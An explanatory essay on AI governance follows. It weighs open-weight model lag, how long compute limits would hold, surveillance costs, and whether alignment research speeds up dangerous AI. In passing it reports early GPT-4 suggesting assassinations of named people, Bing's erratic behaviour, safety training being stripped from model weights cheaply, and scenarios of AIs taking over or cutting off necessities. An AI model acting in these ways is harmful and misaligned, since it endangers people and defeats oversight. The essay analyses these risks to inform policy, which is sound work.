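*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached its score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Kimi came out on November 4, and it keeps growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon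 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it found, for each day, the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher estimated score. Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

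The true lag may be longer. Companies don't release all their best closed models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from the previous December. It had earlier judged another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be eight months behind. The Decoder, which reported the earlier judgment in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, suspects CAISI of having a political agenda.

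Hacking ability matters more for safety than general ability does. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares them using an index that Epoch AI built for the purpose.

| What the researchers compared | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
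|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| General ability, GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | July 2026 | 6 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

So the buffer is probably between three and ten months, and about half a year for hacking. It's unclear whether it is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so its figure has come down, but CAISI thinks Chinese models are falling further behind in general. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models, estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind and that the length of task they can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed ones (reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).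 If those rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, since open models' developers learn a great deal from the closed ones, and the fitted rates are probably not reliable enough to project.

An attacker who has a model's parameters also needs the hardware to run it. The parameters of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader. But Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI from a year or less earlier. An attacker who can't wait for small models to catch up can rent the chips. AISI put the cost of a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 at about $46.

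Running costs also fall. Mozilla found that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, dropped from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) in three years, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

### How long a fixed limit would last

A treaty could forbid the release of dangerous models, but other people might still train their own. How quickly they could do so depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls.

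Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index but was trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a sixth as many. The computation needed to match GPT-4 therefore fell roughly threefold each year, and perhaps faster, since DeepSeek-V3 was the better model.

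Two models are weak evidence for a trend. In the same data, a version of DeepSeek-R1 matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the compute, only three months after Claude came out. General progress in training efficiency can't explain a gap that large in so short a time. Some developers use compute more efficiently than others, and some train on the answers of competitors' models. A threefold yearly fall is therefore an assumption, and slower and faster rates are worth trying too.

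Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train when it first becomes possible. That figure is between Epoch AI's rough estimates for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, both released in 2025. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, so the compute needed would have to fall a hundredfold before anyone could train the capability within that limit. If it fell threefold each year, that would take about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3).

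Training below the limit would still need inspectors' approval if it used 10²² operations or more. But a small group might ignore the inspectors and use the chips that the draft would let people keep outside monitored sites. It allows up to 16 H100s, which could perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year. The table shows how many years it would take before the capability becomes achievable.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Under the 10²⁴ ban | One year's secret training on 16 H100s | Under the 10²² monitoring limit |
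|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 7.6 years | 13.3 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 4.8 years | 8.4 years |
| Tenfold | 2.0 years | 2.3 years | 4.0 years |

At a threefold fall in the compute needed, a small group with 16 H100s could start its secret training run a little less than five years after the capability first became possible. Better chips would bring the date forward. The group would also need data and skilled people, and the compute needed might stop falling before it got that low. These dates also assume the group has access to every improvement in training methods, which a treaty restricting research might prevent.

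### The price of permanent controls

If a dangerous capability eventually fits on ordinary computers, governments that still want to prevent it will have to watch ordinary people. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, examines this kind of situation. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from some glass, a metal object and a battery. Civilisation would probably not have survived, because among billions of people a few would have used it.

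His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is roughly how the world is now. Governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, and countries can't reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few want to destroy civilisation even if doing so would harm them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of economic output for over a decade.

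Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true. He considers slowing dangerous inventions and changing people's motives, but expects neither to be enough in general. A halt to research has to work almost everywhere, and if a thousand people would use a bomb that was easy to make, persuading 900 of them still leaves a hundred. He therefore turns to preventive policing, which would stop individuals before they act, and global governance, which would stop states from causing disaster through arms races or wars. To illustrate how far the policing might have to go, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers check what it finds. He warns that a despotic government could abuse such a system.

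For critics, a decisive objection to permanent policing is that it would give whoever ran it the means to crush every opponent. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes a "world in chains", where a global totalitarian regime uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. *AI acceleration*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, summarises this scenario and notes that permanent oppression could end human potential much as extinction would. Permanent policing could therefore cause a harm as irreparable as the one it is meant to prevent.

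Errors are a problem even if the government means well. Suppose that 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are secretly building something catastrophic, and that the system correctly judges 99.9 percent of both the guilty and the innocent. It would accuse about 8 million innocent people and miss one of the guilty. Officers could investigate further before arresting anyone, but they would have to clear nearly all of the innocent without also clearing any of the guilty, and the one person the system missed might still cause a catastrophe.

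Even much milder controls take great effort. The essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, points out that nuclear non-proliferation has required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because every bomb depends on a scarce physical material. AI chips play a similar role in training the largest models, but a much smaller one once a capability has become cheap.

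Bostrom would reply that if the hypothesis is true, refusing to leave the semi-anarchic condition means accepting devastation. This reply is strong only if resilience can't prevent that devastation. His battery-powered bomb is an extreme case because there is no defence against it. A hacking tool that anyone could run on a laptop would be dangerous, but a world with secure software and good backups could withstand it.

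### Whether bans mainly burden the careful

Critics also object that controls restrict people who obey them but don't stop reckless ones. There are already some signs of this. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models reportedly doesn't cover open-weight ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), some American companies slowed their releases in 2026 because of security risks, while Chinese companies kept training open-weight models to be better at hacking.

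These are cases of voluntary restraint, which appeals most to careful companies. An enforced ban could also reach some of the less careful ones. It might still restrain legitimate companies more than secret projects, but that doesn't make it harmful.

In the earlier example of 190 careful projects and ten unsafe ones, the chance of surviving the year with no defence is about 35 percent. If a ban closed all 190 careful projects but only five of the unsafe ones, the chance of survival would rise to 59 percent, even though every remaining project would be unsafe.

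The objection is stronger if the careful projects were protecting everybody else. If their AIs would have stopped nine out of ten dangerous AIs, the ban would have reduced the chance of survival from about 90 percent to 59 percent. So the critics also need to show that safe AIs are good at containing dangerous ones. A ban that allowed people to keep using existing safe models for defence, as MIRI's draft does, would give up less of this protection.

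### What supporters of controls reply

A limit that erodes can still be worth having. In the example, a fixed ban at 10²⁴ operations keeps the capability out of reach for about four years, whereas open-weight models now take about six months to catch up in hacking. Toner wants a longer adaptation buffer, and this would be a very long one. When she questions people who call for non-proliferation, she finds that many want a delay of a year or two and time for defenders to prepare, which is close to her own view. She thinks they damage their credibility by talking as if the controls had to last forever.

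Governments could also lower the limits as training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues expect this, and their proposed treaty would let members change the thresholds after it takes effect. But lowering them would get harder over time. To keep pace with a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for training, the cap of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to drop to a single chip in about two and a half years, and soon afterwards inspectors would have to count gaming computers too. Toner's uranium example illustrates the same problem.

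Slowing the research would do more than lowering the limits. Scher guesses that making such research a crime would slow progress in efficiency to a tenth of its former speed or less. At a tenth, the 4.2 years in the example would become 42, and a secret group with 16 H100s would have to wait 48 years instead of about five. This is the best answer to the argument from falling costs, which presents the fall as inevitable even though it results from the work of researchers whom a treaty could restrict. But the answer depends entirely on a guess about enforcement.

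Supporters are also less pessimistic about politics than McGinnis was. One commenter on *How powerful AIs get cheap* hopes that the United States and China will agree, out of self-interest, to stop everyone else from developing dangerous AI while continuing to develop it themselves, but calls this currently unlikely. Such an agreement might limit the number of builders, but it would leave the two largest unrestrained.

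The most serious problem for resilience is a harm that people can't undo. People usually adapt by learning from attacks that fail or do limited damage, which is impossible if nobody survives. Scher and colleagues accept that humanity could probably survive even unprecedented catastrophes from the misuse of AI, such as large cyberattacks or engineered pathogens, but their main concern is an AI that takes power permanently. Toner largely agrees. She writes that her argument does not apply to AI takeover, because people have long experience of bad actors getting better tools but none of machines more capable than themselves. She is also pessimistic about humanity's chances if progress is so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

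### Which dangers each approach suits

Resilience suits dangers that recur and leave society able to repair the damage, as most cyberattacks do. Hacking ability spreads within months, but companies can fix software and restore backups, and these measures also protect against human criminals. Controls on AI training can delay such attacks but are unlikely to prevent them for decades without excessive burdens.

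Controls make sense for an AI that could take over, at least while building one requires an enormous data centre. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, similarly separates developments that governments must prohibit, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, from powerful general AI that they have to manage. It calls for prohibitions that are precise and practical to verify. Toner also thinks export controls on chips could realistically limit the number of builders at the frontier, though they can't stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement.

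But once superintelligence can be built, it becomes a fixed level of capability like any other, and the compute needed to reach it will probably start to fall. A ban on large training runs would then protect people for some years, after which something else would have to replace it, unless the ban also slowed research.

Engineered pathogens are the hardest case for resilience. AI that helps design them may become cheap quickly, as hacking tools have. But deaths can't be reversed the way lost data can be restored from a backup, and half a year is not enough to prepare vaccines for an unknown disease. Delaying the release of capable models is therefore valuable here, even if only by a year or two. Controls on materials such as synthetic DNA may last longer, because a terrorist can't copy those materials as easily as a model.

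## Whether work on beneficial AI helps or hinders prevention

People need time to build defences or agree on controls, and research on beneficial AI could give them more time or less. A safe design might make dangerous AI easier to forbid, but it might also make AI more profitable and so lead people to build dangerous AI sooner.

### How a safe design could help

Regulators can't enforce a rule that AI must be safe unless someone can say what counts as safe. Russell's templates for safe design would define this, and inspectors could check whether a company had followed them. Until such templates exist, regulators must use rough substitutes such as limits on compute, which restrict harmless projects along with dangerous ones.

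A safe design could also weaken the motive to build forbidden AI, because people could get AI's benefits lawfully. Suppose a company would gain $100 million from a forbidden AI if it escaped detection, and lose $200 million if inspectors caught it. With no lawful alternative, cheating pays on average unless the chance of detection is above a third. If the company could earn $70 million with an approved design, a chance of detection just over 10 percent would be enough to deter it. A lawful alternative would not deter a doomsday cult, or a government that wanted military dominance.

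In a later essay in his series on the alignment problem, Carlsmith suggests that AI could also make a global pause more achievable by helping to negotiate, monitor and enforce it. Inspectors would have to trust the AI not to hide violations, so the AI would need to be aligned. But Carlsmith adds that if the main obstacle to a pause is a lack of political will, it's unclear how much AI could help.

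### Safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint

Carlsmith's essay also offers a way to see how the two aims affect each other. He compares a developer's capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or used so far, with its safety range, the most powerful AI it could build and use safely. The developer avoids disaster as long as its frontier stays inside its range. Three factors help:

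- Safety progress extends the range.
- Risk evaluation shows where the frontier and the edge of the range are, and where the next step would lead.
- Capability restraint holds development back when the next step would be unsafe.

He compares this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a torch, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

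An example with invented numbers shows how a gain in one factor changes how much is needed from the others. Suppose superintelligence is at 100 on a scale of capability. A developer's best AI is at 40, and the developer could safely build one at up to 50. Without intervention, capability rises by 10 points a year, while safety research raises the safe limit by 5. Both reach 60 after two years. The developer could build superintelligence in year six, but the safe limit won't reach 100 until year ten, so the developer has to delay it by four years to stay safe.

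If safety research extended the range by 8 points a year, the developer would not reach the edge for five years, and would have to hold back for only three months. Better safety research can therefore greatly reduce the need for restraint, while poor risk evaluation increases it. If the developer's tests could be wrong by 5 points, the developer would have to stay 5 points inside its range, and the four-year delay in the original case would become five years.

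Each developer has its own frontier and range. At the original rates, a rival at 35 that could safely go only as far as 38 would leave its range in about seven months. If the leader shared its methods and the rival used them, the rival's range would extend to 50, and the rival would take three years to leave it.

### Whether alignment research speeds up dangerous AI

So far the example assumes that safety research has no effect on how fast AI becomes more capable. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that it does, and that much alignment work brings catastrophic capabilities closer. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

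Nielsen thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever used it, or to the AI itself. Superintelligence would greatly speed up science, and might discover what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways for a small group to do catastrophic damage. Alignment helps bring about superintelligence because customers want AI that does what they ask. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings, made chatbots more useful, and profits from useful AI pay for more powerful AI.

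Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, doesn't expect safeguards to hold back dangerous knowledge for long. He gives the example of Evo 2, a biological model trained on about 128,000 genomes. Its developers trained it without viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and it is very bad at designing viruses that infect people. But anyone can download it, and Nielsen is nearly certain that further training would quickly remove the protection. Medical researchers have a good reason to do that training, because gene therapy uses viruses that can enter human cells.

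Nielsen compares making a powerful AI safe to making matches safe. People control fire mainly through building materials, alarms and inspections. Fire safety cost the United States more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. He wants more of the equivalent for AI, "external alignment", which makes the world outside the AI safer. Companies have less reason to pay for it, since the benefits go mostly to people who aren't their customers.

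*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes several ways in which alignment work could speed up AI development. Alignment can make a product more useful, which attracts investment. Google reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared. Useful AI also helps people develop the next generation. Safety research can produce technical ideas that improve AI in other ways. One team credited interpretability research, the study of how models work inside, with inspiring a way for models to handle longer texts. Warnings about AI's power can also attract people to build it, and worries about its risks played some part in the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Guest and colleagues still expect alignment work to be highly beneficial overall if its supporters guard against these effects.

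Adding a speed-up to the earlier example gives mixed results:

| Yearly gain in safety range | Yearly gain in capability | Time until restraint must begin | Total delay needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10 points | 2 years | 4 years |
| 8 points | 10 points | 5 years | 3 months |
| 8 points | 16 points | 15 months | 2.5 years |
| 6 points | 15 points | 13 months | 4 years 4 months |

If the range grows by 8 points a year and capability by 16, the developer needs a shorter delay than in the original case, but the delay has to begin nine months sooner. That could be worse overall if governments need two years to negotiate. If the range grows by only 6 points and capability by 15, the delay has to begin earlier and last longer.

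Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, has defended that research by arguing that safety researchers are a small part of the field and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. He guesses that his work brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He also thinks that researchers have to solve basic problems before they can make much progress on harder ones. A critic, who credited ChatGPT's success mostly to RLHF, replied that ChatGPT sped up AI as much as roughly $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that people would soon have noticed how good language models had become anyway. Nielsen calls Christiano's defence "thoughtful but unconvincing".

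This dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows what would have happened without RLHF. But RLHF is probably one of the worst cases for alignment research, since it directly improved the product. Guest and colleagues recommend that governments and charities favour work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it increases usefulness. One example is building small misaligned models to study how they fail. Companies have less reason to pay for this work, and it should do less to speed up AI.

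In another reply to *ASI existential risk*, a reader suggests aligning AI to a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. The reader thinks the dangers of such technologies are often foreseeable, as when physicists thought of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission. In Nielsen's own examples, physicists correctly predicted that a bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere, but the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react. A superintelligence might predict such dangers better, but the principle would restrain only the AIs that followed it.

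The same reader points out that AIs running much of the world's infrastructure could act together to cut people off from basic necessities, without inventing anything. Alignment would help prevent this, but screening DNA orders or securing buildings would not. Nielsen accepts that technical alignment is necessary, but treats it as one part of a larger, continuing effort to keep civilisation safe.

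### Safe enough for the developer but not for everyone else

Making an AI somewhat safer can increase the danger if the developer then releases an AI they would otherwise have withheld. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem. Even a selfish developer would not release an AI that was very likely to cause a catastrophe, and society would gain from the release of a very safe one. Between these extremes, releasing the AI may be worth the risk for the developer but not for society.

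David Krueger, an AI researcher whom Guest and colleagues thank for help with this idea, calls it the "ditch of danger" in *Sociotechnical AI safety*. He imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With 8 billion people alive, that is an average of 8,000 deaths. But the owner faces only a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which many people would accept for far less money.

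Suppose a developer will release an AI only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 percent. Alignment research reduces that chance from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, so the developer releases the AI. The AI is now a hundred times safer, but the risk it poses to the world has risen from zero to 0.1 percent because it would not have been released without the research.

This assumes that the developer would certainly have held back without the research. If there was more than a 1 percent chance that it would have released the AI at the higher risk, the research makes the world safer on average. The chance is surely higher for developers who are careless, are in a hurry, or don't believe in the danger. The valley is therefore mainly a problem with developers who are careful enough to refuse a large risk but would accept a smaller one that is still too high for everyone else.

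Wei Dai makes a related argument in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025). Company leaders and officials understand some safety problems and are unlikely to allow the use of an AI until those are solved, but they may overlook or misunderstand others. Solving the problems they understand could then do harm, because it removes their reason to wait while the other problems remain. If so, exposing a problem they have missed may be more useful than fixing one they already understand. One reader doubts that leaders would wait even for problems they understand, and expects competition to make them release an AI even if researchers had clearly shown a 20 percent chance of catastrophe.

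Guest and colleagues suggest that a visible failure can be useful. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved strangely in public in 2023, apparently because the company had not used available alignment techniques. The episode did little harm and made more people aware of the problem. Those techniques could have hidden the misbehaviour without showing how to control a more capable AI.

The main remedies proposed for the dangerous valley are licensing and security. A licensing authority could block an AI's release until it was safe enough for society, and stronger security could stop reckless people from stealing a model and releasing it. With an effective regulator, a developer's willingness to take the risk would no longer determine whether an AI was released.

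### When an aligned AI serves the wrong person

Alignment can also help someone who wants to do harm, as the example of the would-be dictator shows. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem, the principal being the person or organisation whose intentions the AI follows. They add that alignment removes the fear of an accident, which might have discouraged a malicious principal from using the AI. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) similarly warns of what an entirely obedient AI could do for Vladimir Putin or for Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

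Aligning an AI with the intentions of a well-meaning developer, though, makes it harder for customers to misuse. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, and only then to avoid harm. When a tester of the early version, trained only to be helpful, pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI down, the model suggested assassinating leading people in the field and named them. OpenAI never planned to release that version.

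Anyone who has a model's parameters can largely undo its safety training for a few hundred dollars. Guest and colleagues therefore think it is more important to keep malicious people from getting the parameters of powerful models than to stop them from training their own. Misuse by governments is harder to prevent, because the state that licenses AI and guards the parameters may itself want to use AI to do harm.

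### Whether safety research encourages the race

In the Scientific American opinion essay *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt argues more broadly that safety work enables reckless development by letting people believe that someone will solve alignment in time. He argues that nobody will ever have more than a partial solution, and that a superintelligence would exploit any gap. He calls for a worldwide pause on the most advanced AI.

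Hunt raised this with Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, who answered that nothing in the real world is perfect and that a solution only has to be good enough. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose work Hunt relies on, thought that research might raise the chance of success from 1 percent to 2 percent. Hunt thought an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely.

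Whether such a gain is worth having depends on how much the research encourages people to build superintelligence. Suppose that without safety research there is a 50 percent chance that someone builds it and a 1 percent chance that humanity survives if they do. Humanity's overall chance of survival is then 50.5 percent. If research raises the chance of surviving superintelligence to 2 percent but also raises the chance that someone builds it to 60 percent, overall survival falls to about 41 percent. But if research raises the chance of surviving superintelligence from 30 to 60 percent, and the chance that someone builds it still rises from 50 to 60 percent, overall survival rises from 65 to 76 percent. Hunt's conclusion therefore holds only if alignment is close to hopeless or the encouragement is very strong. If alignment is impossible, a pause won't solve it either, and people would have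 to give up superintelligence permanently.

*AI Safety* (2024) makes a similar argument about a climber who will eventually fall. Safety equipment that lets her climb higher harms her, because she will fall further. Likewise, if AI is certain to fail eventually, and more powerful AI does more damage when it fails, then a safety measure that delays the failure until AI is more powerful does harm. This argument is sound if failure is certain. But if the equipment might prevent the fall, or give the climber time to turn back, she may be better off with it.

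### Halt first, alignment first, or both at once

People who want both alignment and controls disagree about which should come first. Their answers depend on how hard they think alignment is and how long they think a halt could last.

Suppose developers are three years from superintelligence. A halt would stop the clock, and if it failed, they would resume with three years still to go. Alignment researchers are equally likely to succeed in any year, and the halt is equally likely to fail in any year. The chance of solving alignment before someone builds superintelligence would then be:

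| Average time needed to solve alignment | No halt | Halt lasting 20 years on average | Halt lasting 100 years on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 78% | 98% | over 99% |
| 10 years | 26% | 75% | 93% |
| 100 years | 3% | 19% | 51% |

Scher and colleagues want to halt AI development first, for decades if necessary, because they expect developers to reach superintelligence before anyone solves alignment. According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders don't think people should attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would use a halt to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and leave alignment to the enhanced humans. This plan makes sense if alignment is extremely hard, but it needs an extremely durable halt. Carlsmith doubts that enhanced humans would automatically be safe, because he thinks people feel secure around one another largely because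 society limits what any individual can do.

OpenAI's former "superalignment" team planned to solve alignment first by building an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then running it on vast amounts of compute to align more powerful systems. One reader of Nielsen's post similarly hopes that AI could do in weeks or months research that might otherwise take 20 to 50 years. A short delay might then be enough, but Scher and colleagues call this plan a gamble, and it also requires other developers to adopt the result quickly.

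Another reader of Nielsen's post prefers to develop AI in a decentralised way, use it to create material abundance and reform institutions, and only then perhaps build an aligned superintelligence. This plan gives society time to prepare only if nobody builds superintelligence in the meantime, so it also needs something close to a halt, although the reader doesn't present it as one.

Carlsmith would pursue several approaches at once and choose whatever most improves humanity's chances at the margin. In the table's middle case, where alignment takes ten years on average, the chance of success starts at 26 percent. Doubling the speed of alignment research raises it to 45 percent, a 20-year halt raises it to 75 percent, and the two together raise it to 89 percent.

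A halt could slow alignment research by denying researchers more advanced models to study. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen when people have systems that are close to being dangerous. But even if research ran at a tenth of its normal speed during the 20-year halt, the chance of success in the middle case would be 38 percent, still higher than 26 percent.
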